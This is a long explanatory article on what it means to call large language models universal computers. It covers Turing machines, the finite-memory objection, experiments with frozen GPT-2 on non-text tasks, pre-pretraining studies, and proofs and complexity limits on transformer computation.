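# Large language models as universal computers: what the claim means and how it is tested

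## What it means to call a language model a universal computer

A large language model is a program that takes in a passage of text and assigns a probability to each token (a word or part of a word) that could come next. A chatbot such as ChatGPT or Claude writes its replies by using these probabilities to choose a token, adding it to the passage and running the model again. A universal computer is a machine that can carry out any procedure someone can write down as exact steps, given enough time and memory. A laptop is a universal computer, but a pocket calculator with a fixed set of keys is not.

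Some researchers consider language models universal computers, and others disagree. Poggio and Buchet (2026), in *Are Transformers Just "Stochastic Parrots"?*, answer critics who regard the models as statistical mimics by calling the transformer, the network design behind most language models, "a fully capable, programmable computer". Wiedermann and van Leeuwen (2024), in *Large Language Models and the Extended Church-Turing Thesis*, argue that no single language model can imitate every computer, because a language model is a finite device. Both views can be right, because "universal computer" can refer to at least five different claims, and distinguishing them requires some theory from the 1930s.

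### Turing machines and the universal machine

The standard definition of mechanical computation comes from Alan Turing's *On Computable Numbers, with an Application to the Entscheidungsproblem* (1936). Turing began with a person calculating on paper and kept only what the calculation needs. He replaced the paper with a tape of squares, each blank or holding one symbol. He replaced the person with a device that has a finite number of internal states, because human memory is limited. The device scans one square at a time. Its state and the scanned symbol determine which symbol it writes, which way it moves along the tape, and which state it enters next.

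The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Turing Machines* describes a machine with two states and four rules. We call the states A and B and count a blank square as 0.

| State | Symbol read | Writes | Moves | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | right | B |
| A | 1 | 0 | right | B |
| B | 0 | 1 | right | A |
| B | 1 | 1 | right | A |

The machine starts in state A on a blank tape, where every cell holds 0. It reads 0, writes 0, moves right and enters state B. It then reads another 0, writes 1, moves right and returns to state A. After four steps it has written 0101 and is back in state A, so it will keep alternating 0 and 1 forever. It never uses the second and fourth rules because it never reads a 1.

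Another machine in the same entry adds two numbers with six rules. It represents a number *n* as a row of *n* + 1 ones, so 3 + 4 appears as four ones, a gap and five ones. The machine erases the first one, fills the gap with a one, moves back to the left end and erases one more. Eight ones remain, which represent 7. The rules don't depend on the size of the numbers, so they would also add two thousand-digit numbers correctly, though no real tape would be long enough to hold them in this notation.

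Each of these machines does one job. Turing also described a universal machine, which can do the job of any other without being changed itself. Its tape has two regions. The first holds the rule table of the machine it is imitating, encoded in letters (state 3 becomes DAAA, symbol 1 becomes DC). The second holds a running record of that machine's tape, position and state. The universal machine finds the rule that matches the latest record, uses it to write the next record, and repeats. The program and the data are both text that it compares and copies. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis* (1997) describes the universal machine as a bare-bones logical model of almost every modern digital computer. A system is Turing-complete if it can compute everything that Turing machines can.

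The Church-Turing thesis holds that a Turing machine can compute whatever any effective method can. A method is effective if it consists of finitely many exact instructions, reaches its result in finitely many steps, and requires no insight from a person carrying it out with pencil and paper. The thesis has no proof because "requires no insight" is an informal idea. The main reason to believe it is that Turing and the logician Alonzo Church tried to make the idea precise in quite different ways and arrived at exactly the same functions. The thesis covers which results a machine can reach, but not how it reaches them or how long that takes.

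### The model and the loop around it

Cui, Wei and He (2026), in *Position*, give a description of a language model that is precise enough to compare with a Turing machine. The model is a fixed function *T*. Its input is a string of at most *N* tokens, where *N* is the length of the context window, and its output is a probability for every token in the vocabulary. A decoding rule *D* turns those probabilities into one token, for instance by taking the most probable. If *w* is the current content of the window, the next token is

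$$\hat{x} = D(T(w)).$$

The context manager, which is ordinary software, stores the new token and determines what the window will hold at the next step. As long as everything fits in the window, it adds each token to the end of the text, a process called autoregressive decoding.

*T* contains billions of numbers, called weights, that determine which probabilities it produces for each input. To set them, a training program shows the network a stretch of text, compares its probabilities with the token that actually came next, and adjusts every weight slightly to make that token more probable. Later rounds of training reward answers that people or automatic checkers prefer. The weights are then fixed, so in ordinary use anything that differs between conversations has to enter through the context window, which is why the prompt matters so much.

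Poggio and Buchet locate the program in the weights. On their account, the programmer is gradient descent, which adjusts the weights during training, and a new program requires new weights, just as a simple Turing machine needs a new rule table for a new job. Lewandowski, Machado and Schuurmans (2026), in *Universal computation is intrinsic to language model decoding*, locate the program in the prompt and say that training makes the model easier to program. On this view, one set of weights can run every program, which is the property that makes a Turing machine universal.

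One run of *T* does a fixed amount of work, however hard the question. A model can do more work by writing out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, because the next run can read every token written so far. Asked for 147 + 255, it can first write that 7 + 5 is 12, so put down 2 and carry 1, and then add the tens. Boman (2026), in *Understanding LLM Failures*, treats a language model as a Turing machine with several tapes and explains the benefit of chain of thought as computation moved onto the output tape. Meijer, in *Virtual Machinations*, compares the model to an ordinary computer instead. The window corresponds to working memory, and documents that software fetches into it correspond to pages an operating system brings in from disk. Outside tools, such as a weather service, correspond to instructions.

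### Finite memory

A Turing machine has an unlimited tape for memory, but every machine that anyone has built has limited memory. Theorists assume unlimited memory and time so that no function fails to count as computable merely because somebody's machine was too small. Some functions therefore count as computable even though they would need more memory than all the atoms in the universe could provide, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. When people call a laptop universal, they mean that it could run any program given enough memory, and the word can mean no more than that for a language model.

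The most common objection to the claim that language models are universal computers is that a language model is only a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of states and no tape to write on. Wiedermann and van Leeuwen argue that a model with fixed weights, finite precision and no outside memory consists of a finite number of bits, so it can be in only a finite number of states, and some finite automaton (strictly a transducer, which also produces output) behaves identically. Their proof is only an outline, but the argument is short and hard to dispute.

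A laptop, like a language model with a finite window, has a finite number of possible states, so both are finite automata. A model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and a window of 100,000 tokens has 10^500,000 different windows, a number half a million digits long. A laptop with 16 gigabytes of memory is a much larger automaton, because the number of states its memory can be in is about 39 billion digits long.

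The objection is right about a bare model, which must fail, at some length, on any task whose memory needs grow without limit, such as checking whether a string of any length reads the same backwards. A bare model is therefore not Turing-complete. But a Turing machine is a finite device attached to a tape, and Wiedermann and van Leeuwen grant that a language model could serve as the finite device if something else supplied the tape. The power of the combined system then depends on what supplies the tape. Cui and colleagues show that the choice of context manager can leave the same model no stronger than a finite automaton or make the whole system Turing-complete. A context manager that can run Python programs makes the system Turing-complete whatever model it contains.

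### Five readings of the claim

With these parts in hand, the slogan splits into five claims that an experiment or a proof could bear on.

| Reading | A result that would support it | A result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Some setting of a transformer's weights simulates any program. | A proof that shows how to choose the weights for any given Turing machine | A proof that some computable task defeats every setting, even with unlimited steps and memory |
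| 2. A particular trained model, run in a loop with memory, can be made to run any program. | A prompt under which a named model carries out every rule of a universal machine without error | A rule that the model gets wrong under every encoding and prompt, or evidence that the surrounding code does the computing |
| 3. Training on text builds computation that other data can reuse. | A text-trained network, its weights frozen, that beats an untrained one on images or strings of bits | An untrained network of the same design that does equally well |
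| 4. A trained model carries out stated rules correctly for as many steps as they take. | Accuracy as high after ten thousand steps as after ten | Accuracy that sinks as the steps mount up, though no single step gets harder |
| 5. When a model succeeds, it runs a general procedure and does not recall stored patterns. | Right answers on new, longer and reworded problems, with internal parts that match the steps of a procedure | Errors that gather exactly where a known shortcut would go wrong |

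A strong result for one reading does not establish the others, although researchers fairly often use it that way. For example, the first reading requires only that suitable weights exist, which does not show that training finds them, just as the existence of some arrangement of transistors that plays perfect chess does not mean that anyone has built it.

Evidence for the second reading is not necessarily evidence for the third. Lewandowski and colleagues found a prompt under which Llama 4, an open model from Meta, correctly carries out all 1,857 rules of a universal Lag system, a rule system that reads symbols at the front of a string and appends new ones at the end. This directly supports the second reading. But they got the same performance from networks with random weights, which had never been trained on text, after training a separate translator to encode and decode the symbols. Since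 this kind of universality doesn't depend on training on text, it cannot be evidence that such training builds anything reusable.

Reading 2 does not imply reading 4 either. In that demonstration an automated search found the prompt, and outside code slid the window along the string and gave the model two symbols at a time. If a user types in some rules and asks for five thousand steps, the model must also keep track of its own place. Lewandowski and colleagues argue that when language models fail at reasoning tests, the cause is the prompt and cannot be an inherent computational limit, since some prompt would produce the right behaviour. That follows if reading 2 holds, but it is little help to a user who has only the prompt they wrote. Cui and colleagues rightly point out that Turing-completeness does not establish whether a model can acquire a solution, generalise it or use it reliably.

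Reading 5 neither implies that a system is a universal computer nor follows from it. A pocket calculator runs a general procedure for addition, up to the width of its display, but is not a universal computer. A model that faithfully follows the rules of column addition when a prompt lists them may still take a shortcut when asked directly for the sum.

### Procedures, patterns and heuristics

The fifth reading contrasts a "general procedure" with a "stored pattern", but omits an important third possibility, the heuristic. A *memorised pattern* is a stored answer or surface regularity that works only on inputs close to the training data. A *learned procedure* is a way of computing, acquired in training, that gives right answers across a class of inputs, including unseen ones. A *heuristic* lies between them. It is a partial rule that is right for some inputs and can combine with other partial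 rules. Nobody can see directly which of these a network uses, so definitions of them are useful only if they lead to predictions.

| Test | Memorised pattern | Heuristic | Learned procedure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unseen inputs | Wrong, unless a near copy was in the training data | Right where the partial rule applies, with errors in predictable places | Right |
| Longer inputs | Wrong | Less and less accurate, as each added part is another chance to err | Right while memory and steps suffice |
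| Changed wording or rules | Breaks when the wording drifts; repeats the old answer when the rules change | Survives any change that leaves its cue intact | Unmoved by wording; obeys a new rule only if the procedure takes the rule as an input |
| Altered internal parts | Some stored answers vanish and the rest stay | Accuracy drops mostly on inputs that match the damaged rule | Damage to one step spoils every input that needs that step |

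Failure under changed rules does not show that the answers under the original rules came from memory. Someone who has learned to add in base ten, and has never heard of other bases, follows a real procedure but will fail in base eight. That failure is evidence only that they lack a procedure that works in every base.

A language model writes the answer to an addition problem from left to right, but carries travel from right to left, so the first digit depends on columns the model has not yet written. *The Lookahead Limitation* (Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann, 2025) proposes that some models use a heuristic that looks only one column ahead. This is enough for 147 + 293, because the tens column gives 4 + 9 = 13, which carries a 1 whatever the units are, so the first digit is 1 + 2 + 1 = 4. For 147 + 255, the tens column gives 9, which carries only if the units column carries into it. The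 heuristic doesn't include the units column, so the first digit becomes a guess between 3 and 4 that will be wrong half the time.

Baeumel and colleagues tested Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B, two small models from 2023 and 2024, on sums sorted by carry pattern. The models got the first digit right when looking one column ahead was enough, and often got it wrong when the middle column summed to 9, which is the error pattern in the table's first row. Baeumel and colleagues predict 97.4% accuracy on the first digit, but they treat the 19 possible column sums as equally likely. Since 10 of the 100 possible digit pairs sum to 9, the prediction should be 95%. Without a worked example in the prompt, Gemma scored 97.1% and Mistral 94.6%. These results fit both predictions about equally well, so the pattern of errors is better evidence than the accuracy figures.

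Altering a model's internal parts gives another kind of evidence. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) examined individual neurons in four models released between 2021 and 2024 while the models did arithmetic with small whole numbers. One neuron in Llama3-8B became active on subtractions whose result lay between 150 and 180, and raised the probability of answers in that range. Others responded to properties such as an even first number. On 226 − 68, several such neurons each slightly raise the probability of 158, and their effects add up. When the researchers switched off all neurons of one type, accuracy fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95%, and it fell more on problems that matched the type than on problems that did not. This pattern fits neither a stored table, which would have lost isolated entries, nor a single procedure, which would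 have failed on all kinds of problems.

Those experiments used numbers up to about 1,000, a range small enough that the model could have been using a table. There are 1,000 × 1,000 = 1,000,000 ordered pairs of numbers from 0 to 999. A model with billions of weights could store a million sums, and its training text might contain many of them. A perfect score on three-digit addition is therefore compatible with all three explanations.

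There are 9 billion ten-digit numbers, and so about 8 × 10^19 ordered pairs of them to add. No training set holds that many sums, and a model's weights could not store them, because even a model with a trillion weights would have to fit about 80 million answers into each one. A model that correctly adds randomly chosen ten-digit numbers is therefore not looking up the answers in a stored table.

A model that solves addition problems it could not have memorised may still be using heuristics. Suppose a heuristic predicts each carry by looking only at the next column to the right. With random digits, that column sums to 9 one time in ten, and the heuristic then guesses wrong half the time, so each affected digit has a 5% chance of being wrong. A ten-digit sum has nine places where this can happen, so the heuristic gets the whole answer right with probability 0.95^9, or about 63%. A heuristic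 that looks two columns ahead can go wrong only when both columns sum to 9. It would score about 96%, which many benchmarks would count as mastery of addition.

Random problems are thus a poor way to tell a good heuristic from a procedure, so a tester has to choose problems deliberately. For example, adding 5,555,555,555 to 4,444,444,442 gives 9,999,999,997, while adding it to 4,444,444,447 gives 10,000,000,002. The two problems differ only in the last digit of one number, but every digit of the answer changes. A rule that looks only a few columns ahead can't distinguish the two problems when it writes the first digit.

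## A network trained on text and reused, frozen, on images and bit strings

Reading 3 is about whether a network can reuse what it learned from text on data other than text, such as images, proteins or strings of bits. Lu, Grover and colleagues tested this in *Pretrained Transformers as Universal Computation Engines* (2021), using GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. They left nearly all of its weights unchanged and trained the rest to recognise images, solve puzzles with bits and classify proteins by shape.

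Lu and colleagues use "universal computation" to mean "the ability to learn representations for predictive learning across diverse modalities", where a modality is a kind of data. This definition does not involve Turing-completeness. Their network processes an input of limited length once and outputs an answer, so it has no loop or tape, and they don't give it a program to run.

### Which parts were frozen

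The GPT-2 model in most of the experiments has twelve layers. Each layer has an attention part, which lets a position take in information from earlier positions, and a feedforward part, which works on each position separately. Lu and colleagues froze both parts in every layer and trained four other parts of the model. These are the counts for CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes.

| Trained part | What it does | Weights |
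|---|---|---|
| Input layer | Turns each image patch into the 768 numbers that the network works with | 13,056 |
| Positional embeddings | Mark where each patch stands in the sequence | 49,152 |
| Layer norm | Rescales and shifts the signals inside each layer | 36,864 |
| Output layer | Turns the signal at the last position into a score for each class | 7,680 |

The total is 106,752 weights, or 0.086% of the network's 124 million. (The paper misprints two of the counts, but its percentage is right.)

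None of the trained parts can move information between positions. If the answer depends on comparing two patches, the frozen attention has to combine information from them, although the trained parts can influence which positions it attends to. This makes the experiment a reasonable test of whether the frozen weights, learned from text, are useful on other kinds of data.

### The tasks and the scores

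In the bit memory task, the network receives five strings of 1,000 random bits, then one of them again with about half its bits hidden, and has to restore the hidden bits. In bit XOR, it receives two strings of five bits and has to mark the places where they differ. ListOps consists of nested operations on lists of digits, such as [MAX 4 3 [MIN 2 3] 1 0], whose answer is 4. MNIST is a set of handwritten digits. CIFAR-10 is used twice, once with the images split into patches and once with them in grey and fed in one pixel at a time, as a sequence of 1,024 tokens. In the protein task, the network assigns a chain of amino acids to one of 1,195 folds.

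The table gives the percentage of correct answers. The fully trained transformers started from random weights and were trained only on the task. In the other four columns, the attention and feedforward parts stayed frozen, and the columns differ only in where those parts came from.

| Task | Fully trained | Frozen, from text | Frozen, random | Frozen, from bit memory | Frozen, from images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
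| Bit memory | 100 | 100 | 75.8 | 100 | 100 |
| Bit XOR | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| ListOps | 38 | 38.4 | 34.3 | 35.4 | 37.4 |
| MNIST | 99.1 | 98.0 | 91.7 | 97.8 | 97.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | 70.3 | 68.2 | 61.7 | 62.6 | 72.5 |
| CIFAR-10 by pixel | 42 | 38.6 | 36.1 | 36.7 | 43.0 |
| Protein folds | 9 | 12.7 | 9.3 | 7.8 | 7.5 |

Lu and colleagues concluded that the frozen text-trained network performs about as well as a fully trained one. In their main comparison, the frozen network scores 72.1% on CIFAR-10, higher than the fully trained transformer, but that score comes from a 36-layer GPT-2. The fully trained results for ListOps, CIFAR-10 by pixel and protein folds come from earlier papers by other groups, which used smaller models.

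### What the random networks imply

The frozen random networks do surprisingly well. On CIFAR-10, where guessing would get 10%, the random network gets 61.7%. Training on text adds only 6.5 points to that, and it adds nothing on bit XOR. A high score from a frozen text-trained network is therefore weak evidence for reading 3, and the relevant measure is its margin over the random network.

Random layers can be useful because they mix the input in many ways, and the trained output layer can pick out the mixtures that help. Engineers have long used this technique, called reservoir computing. The transformer's design also matters. A frozen random LSTM, an older kind of network that reads its input in order, reached only 43.5% on CIFAR-10 even after Lu and colleagues gave it several of the transformer's features.

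The 0.086% of parameters that were trained also matter more than their small number suggests. With only the output layer trained, the text-trained network scored 23% on MNIST. Training the layer norm as well raised the score to 96%. Lu and colleagues say that the frozen weights do the bulk of the computation. That is true of the amount of arithmetic, but on MNIST this arithmetic was of little use until training adjusted the scales inside the layers.

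Some of the random network's scores are also close to what much simpler methods achieve. On MNIST it does no better than a linear classifier on the raw pixels, which gets about 92%. On bit memory, a model that copies the visible bits and guesses the hidden ones would get 75% of all bits right, so the random network, at 75.8%, had barely begun to find the matching string. The text-trained network found it every time, and a map of its attention shows that it attends to the string that resembles the damaged one.

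Training changes the typical size of the weights in each layer, and that change alone might explain even this margin. Lu and colleagues tested this by drawing random weights with the same mean and spread, layer by layer, as those of the trained GPT-2. These networks scored 100% on bit memory, 97.2% on MNIST and 37.4% on ListOps, recovering most of the gain from training on text. On CIFAR-10 they scored 56.5%, worse than ordinary random weights. So the specific values that GPT-2 learned matter for photographs, but on several of the other tasks random weights with a suitable mean and spread do nearly as well.

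Text-trained networks learned faster than randomly initialized ones. They took about 500 training steps to learn bit XOR, compared with 20,000 for the random networks, and were two to four times as fast on most other tasks. There was no difference on proteins or on CIFAR-10 images split into patches.

### The learning rate

Within months, Rothermel, Li and colleagues (2021) showed in *Don't Sweep your Learning Rate under the Rug* that the comparison with full training had depended on the learning rate, which sets how much each training step changes the weights. Training is slow if the rate is too small and can fail if it is too large. Lu and colleagues had used 0.001 for nearly everything. That rate suits a network with few trainable weights, but for a fully trainable one it is just below the point where accuracy collapses.

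Rothermel and colleagues tried learning rates from 0.000001 to 0.01 for every kind of network and chose the best on a separate validation set, which the original code lacked. They ran each experiment three times. They also repaired the ListOps data. The original code cut sequences off at 512 tokens, although some ran to 2,000, and dropped the closing brackets. Without closing brackets, [MIN 5 [MAX 2 7] 1], which equals 1, looks the same as [MIN 5 [MAX 2 7 1]], which equals 5. No network could have done well on this data, which partly explains why every score in the ListOps row above is below 40%.

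| Starting weights and training | ListOps | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 by pixel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random, frozen | 38.9 | 98.0 | 61.8 | 44.2 |
| From text, frozen | 46.1 | 98.5 | 66.3 | 54.7 |
| Random, all weights trained | 57.6 | 98.7 | 77.8 | 62.0 |
| From text, all weights trained | 56.3 | 99.0 | 77.7 | 67.8 |

Contrary to the original claim, a frozen network does not match a fully trained one. On CIFAR-10 it trails by more than 11 points. When Lu and colleagues unfroze the whole text-trained GPT-2 (last row), training diverged and CIFAR-10 accuracy fell to 32.9%, which made freezing seem beneficial. With a suitable learning rate, the same procedure reaches 77.7%.

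The advantage of text-trained weights over random ones survived. Among frozen networks it appears on all four tasks, and on CIFAR-10 by pixel it grew from 2.5 points to 10.5. On MNIST it shrank from 6.3 points to 0.5, so the first set of margins was not reliable either. Starting from text-trained weights also helps when every weight is free to change, by 5.8 points on CIFAR-10 by pixel and slightly on MNIST, but it makes no clear difference on the other two tasks. The frozen networks' advantage is a positive result by the standard set for reading 3. It would be stronger if Rothermel and colleagues had also included random weights matched to GPT-2's in size.

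Lu and colleagues toned down some of their wording. The abstract of the first version, from March 2021, says that training on text "improves performance" on other data, while the June revision says that it "can improve" it. The version that Lu, Grover and colleagues (2022) published at the AAAI conference adds that they froze the network to study what it already contained, "and not for performance purposes", and that each accuracy comes from a single run. The conference lists it under a narrower title, *Frozen Pretrained Transformers as Universal Computation Engines*, but the paper itself keeps the old title. This version does not cite Rothermel and colleagues, and its main chart still shows the frozen network level with full training.

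### Structured data first, text second

Training on bit strings might also prepare a network for text. Researchers trained networks on music or code before language as early as 2020, and since 2025 the idea has grown into a small field called pre-pretraining. A program generates sequences that have a strict structure but no meaning. The model trains briefly on these and then on text in the usual way, with all its weights free to change.

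Hu, Petty and colleagues (2025), in *Between Circuits and Chomsky*, used strings of brackets in which every opening bracket is eventually closed. In their largest experiment, with a model of a billion weights, this lowered perplexity on text by about 2%. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next token, so lower is better.

In *Universal pre-training by iterated random computation*, Bloem (2025) starts with pure noise and passes it through a randomly chosen program. The output has some structure because a computation produced it, and a second random program can add more. Bloem proves that under controlled conditions each round brings the data closer to the universal distribution, which gives every string the probability that a universal machine would print it when fed random bits. The proof does not guarantee that the data ever reaches that distribution. A model trained on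 such data would in theory be somewhat prepared for any pattern that a computer can generate.

The largest gains came from cellular automata, grids of cells that all update together by one local rule. Lee, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata*, used a 12 × 12 grid whose cells take one of ten values, with a small random neural network as the rule. Each training sequence shows successive states of one grid under a new rule, so the model has to work out the rule from the earlier states to predict the next one. After first training on 164 million tokens of these sequences, models with up to 3 billion weights reached up to 6% lower perplexity on ordinary text than the baseline, and matched its final perplexity up to 1.6 times as fast. Starting with the automata even worked better than starting with 1.6 billion tokens of good text.

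In *Procedural Pretraining*, Jiang, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) needed far less. They first trained models on exercises such as sorting and removing duplicates, and a few million tokens, 0.1% to 0.3% of the total, were enough for a clear gain. The models then matched the baseline using 55% of the usual web text, 67% of the code or 86% of the mathematics.

These results were challenged in much the same way as those for the frozen GPT-2. In *Rethinking Pre-pretraining*, Stern, Rocktäschel (who also worked on the learning-rate critique) and colleagues (2026) repeated one of the automata experiments and got a 5.4% improvement. They then made the random starting values of the baseline's token embeddings (the numbers that stand for each token) fifty times smaller. This change alone improved the baseline by 9.0%, and the advantage of the automata disappeared.

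Lee and colleagues tuned the learning rate for each method and showed that copying simple statistics of the trained weights does not reproduce the gain. Jiang and colleagues showed that shuffling the trained weights within each layer destroys it. Both controls are good evidence that the warm-up leaves real structure in the weights. But they don't show that the model trained on text alone had a fair start, and it did not have one in the experiment that Stern and colleagues repeated.

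Stern and colleagues also tested whether the warm-up is a good use of computing. When every method got the same amount of computing, warming up on brackets, automata or a third artificial language never beat training on text alone, even when the text-only model had to reread the same 100 million tokens many times. When the warm-up was added on top of the text training, it helped models that then saw only 50 or 100 million tokens of text, but the benefit was gone by a billion tokens. The models also began to lose their skill at the artificial task as soon as they started training on text. This counts somewhat against the idea that the warm-up installs lasting machinery, though a model could forget the task and still keep some useful part of what it had learned.

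Their models had fewer than a billion weights. In *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior*, Yamaguchi, Inaba and colleagues (2026) trained models with up to 7 billion weights, and trained those with 3 billion on up to 100 billion tokens of text. Warming up on brackets raised the average score on ten benchmarks by about 1.3 points at 3 billion weights and 0.6 at 7 billion. An equally long warm-up on ordinary text had almost no effect at the sizes where they tried it. The two papers conflict less than their titles suggest, because one mainly measures how well models predict text and the other how well they answer questions. But Yamaguchi and colleagues did not vary the starting weights, so the same doubt applies to their gains.

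### Is text special?

Training on data other than text can also produce a network that is reusable on other tasks. In the 2021 experiments, a network trained on images beat the text-trained one on photographs, and a network trained only to remember bits nearly matched the text-trained one on MNIST. Lee and colleagues report transfer between text and automata in both directions.

The benefit also depends on how the data is structured. Jiang and colleagues shuffled the tokens inside their artificial sequences, which kept the same symbols but destroyed their order, and the benefit vanished on tests of skills such as recall and arithmetic. Yamaguchi and colleagues found that training on an exercise in removing duplicates, which is perfectly orderly, lowered benchmark scores by 7.2 points. They explain that the exercise only requires a record of which tokens have appeared. Predicting a closing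 bracket or a cell in an automaton requires the model to look back to one particular earlier position. Jiang and colleagues had found the same exercise helpful, but they used a few million tokens of it and Yamaguchi and colleagues used about a billion, so the amount of data may matter as much as the kind.

The best candidate for what carries over is the ability to look things up earlier in a sequence. Some attention heads (separate units of attention) search for earlier occurrences of the current token, and models trained on automata had 22 times as many of these heads as random networks. Training on brackets raised small models' accuracy at finding one item in a long list from about 10% to 98%. Text requires the same skill, for example when a name recurs, and so does bit memory. The evidence is mixed on which parts of the network hold this ability. Lee and colleagues found that the attention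 parts carry most of the benefit for text, whereas Jiang and colleagues got better results on text by keeping only the feedforward parts.

Models learn some things from text that they cannot learn from synthetic data such as bracket sequences. *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data* (2026) describes models that got steadily better at predicting natural data without training on any, but that could not learn facts about the world in this way, such as the capital of France.

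## Proofs that a transformer can simulate any Turing machine

The experiments on frozen networks tested what the networks had learned in training. Reading 1 requires only that suitable weights exist, whether or not training would produce them, so it can be established by a mathematical proof. The best-known proof is by Pérez, Marinković and Barceló, who published it in *On the Turing Completeness of Modern Neural Network Architectures* (2019) and expanded it in *Attention is Turing-Complete* (2021).

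A Turing machine overwrites its tape as it runs, while a transformer can only add tokens to the end of a text. The proofs therefore use the text as a log of everything the machine has done.

### A log in place of a tape

Each token the network writes records one step of the Turing machine: the symbol the machine wrote, the direction it moved and the state it entered. The text doesn't include the tape itself, but it contains enough information to reconstruct any square.

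Suppose a Turing machine has two states, A and B, and starts in A on square 0 of a tape full of 0s. At each step it changes the symbol it reads from 0 to 1 or from 1 to 0. It then moves right and enters B if it was in A, or moves left and enters A if it was in B.

| Step | State | Square | Symbol read | Log entry (writes, moves, enters) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 0 | 0, blank | 1, +1, B |
| 2 | B | 1 | 0, blank | 1, −1, A |
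| 3 | A | 0 | 1, from step 1 | 0, +1, B |
| 4 | B | 1 | 1, from step 2 | 0, −1, A |
| 5 | A | 0 | 0, from step 3 | 1, +1, B |

Only the last column appears in the text. To write the entry for step 5, the network must first recover the rest of that row. The latest entry contains the state, A. The square is the sum of all past moves, +1 − 1 + 1 − 1 = 0. The symbol is the one the machine last wrote on square 0. It wrote there at steps 1 and 3, and the entry for step 3 has a 0. The rule for state A and symbol 0 then gives the new entry.

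A transformer has parts that can do each of these jobs. An attention head computes a weighted average, so a head that weights all earlier entries equally outputs the mean of the past moves. Before step 4 the moves are +1, −1 and +1, so their mean is 1/3, which with three entries corresponds to square 1. Pérez and colleagues attach numbers such as 1/*i* to the *i*-th place in the text, which lets later layers compare squares even though averaging divides each position by the number of moves.

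A second attention head then compares the current square with the square at every earlier step and copies the symbol from the most recent match. If the machine has never visited the square, the network uses the input symbol there, or a blank.

The feed-forward part applies the rule, with one neuron for each line of the rule table. Each neuron adds 1 if the state matches its line and 1 if the symbol matches, subtracts 1, and outputs the result if it is positive or 0 otherwise. The neuron for the matching rule therefore outputs 1 + 1 − 1 = 1, and all the others output 0. The machine in the table needs four neurons. Other machines need a different set, but one encoder layer to read the input and three decoder layers are enough for any Turing machine.

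### What the proof assumes

The network has to calculate exactly. After a million steps, neighbouring squares produce averages that differ by one millionth. Many language models use a 16-bit number format, bfloat16, whose values between 0.5 and 1 are 1/256 apart, so rounding would make neighbouring squares indistinguishable after a few hundred steps. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2024) greatly reduced the precision required. Its construction needs a number of bits proportional to the logarithm of the text's length, so doubling the text adds only a fixed number of bits. It also uses the decoder-only design of GPT and its successors.

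Pérez and colleagues also use hard attention, which puts all its weight on the position with the highest score. Real models use softmax attention, which gives every position some weight. If the right log entry scores 10 points above all the others, softmax gives it e^10, or about 22,000, times the weight of each. With 1,000 other entries, it gets 96% of the total weight, but with a million it gets 2%. Jiang, Hahn and colleagues have since proved a version with softmax in *Softmax Transformers are Turing-Complete*, though it still uses unlimited precision.

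The last assumption is an unlimited context window. The log grows by one token per step, and the network must keep every entry because it may need any of them again. This is true even when the Turing machine uses only two squares of tape, as in the example.

### What one pass can compute

All these proofs rely on the transformer writing out intermediate steps. In *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) proved that a transformer that has to answer without such steps can solve only problems in TC0 if its precision grows only logarithmically with input length. TC0 is the class of problems that circuits of fixed depth can solve with a polynomial number of gates, including majority gates, which output 1 when more than half of their inputs are 1. The limit holds because the transformer has the same number of layers for any input length, and majority gates can add up a long list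 of short numbers at a fixed depth.

Tracking shuffled cups illustrates what a transformer probably can't do in one pass. Suppose there are two cups and a long list of instructions, each of which says to swap them or leave them alone. A circuit of fixed depth can find the final order by checking whether the number of swaps is odd. With five cups, each instruction rearranges all five, and nobody knows a similar shortcut. The obvious method is to combine neighbouring instructions in pairs, which turns 1,024 instructions into 512, then 256, and after ten rounds into one. The number of rounds grows with the logarithm of the list's length, and circuits whose depth grows this way form the class NC1. David Barrington proved in 1989 that the five-cup problem is as hard as anything in NC1. If TC0 is smaller than NC1, no transformer can solve it in one pass for lists of every length.

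The five-cup limit is conditional because it assumes that TC0 is smaller than NC1, which is still an open question. *Learning to Read Events for Exact State Tracking with Frozen Language Models* (2026) calls this a standard conjecture. *Depth Lower Bounds for ReLU Networks with Binary Inputs* (2026) notes that nobody has an explicit lower bound against TC0 circuits deeper than a small constant. This year's AI-written proof that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP, does not help. Lance Fortnow explains in *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), on the blog Computational Complexity, that the proof provides no technique for separating the traditional classes.

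Other limits on a single pass do not depend on an unproven conjecture. A computer can simulate any circuit family of the kind in Merrill and Sabharwal's proof using working memory that grows only logarithmically with input length, and theorists have known since the 1960s that some problems need far more. One such problem is deciding whether a logical formula with many nested "for all" and "there exists" clauses is true. No log-precision transformer can do this in one pass at every input length, so reading 1 is false without written steps.

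Transformers with a fixed number of bits are weaker still. According to *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* (2026), London and Kanade proved in 2025 that if every operation is rounded to constant precision, the transformer falls within AC0, which is TC0 without majority gates. Mathematicians proved in the 1980s that AC0 circuits cannot tell whether a string contains an odd number of 1s, so such a transformer fails at some length even with two cups. Log-precision transformers probably cannot solve every problem in TC0 either, which *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* lists as a conjecture.

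These limits concern inputs of unbounded length. *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* (Liu, Ash and colleagues, 2023) proved that a depth proportional to the logarithm of the input length is enough for any finite automaton, since a network can do roughly one round of pairing per layer. A million shuffles take 20 rounds, and Llama3-8B has 32 layers. The TC0 limit is therefore not a sufficient explanation when a model of that size loses track of five cups after fifty shuffles. *Learning to Read Events for Exact State Tracking with Frozen Language Models* also notes that the bound does not establish the cause of errors on finite tests.

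### How power grows with the number of steps

Writing out intermediate steps removes the five-cup limit. The model writes the arrangement of the cups after each shuffle, so each new token depends only on the previous arrangement and the next shuffle. This takes about *n* steps for *n* shuffles, and far fewer steps would not help with every problem of this kind.

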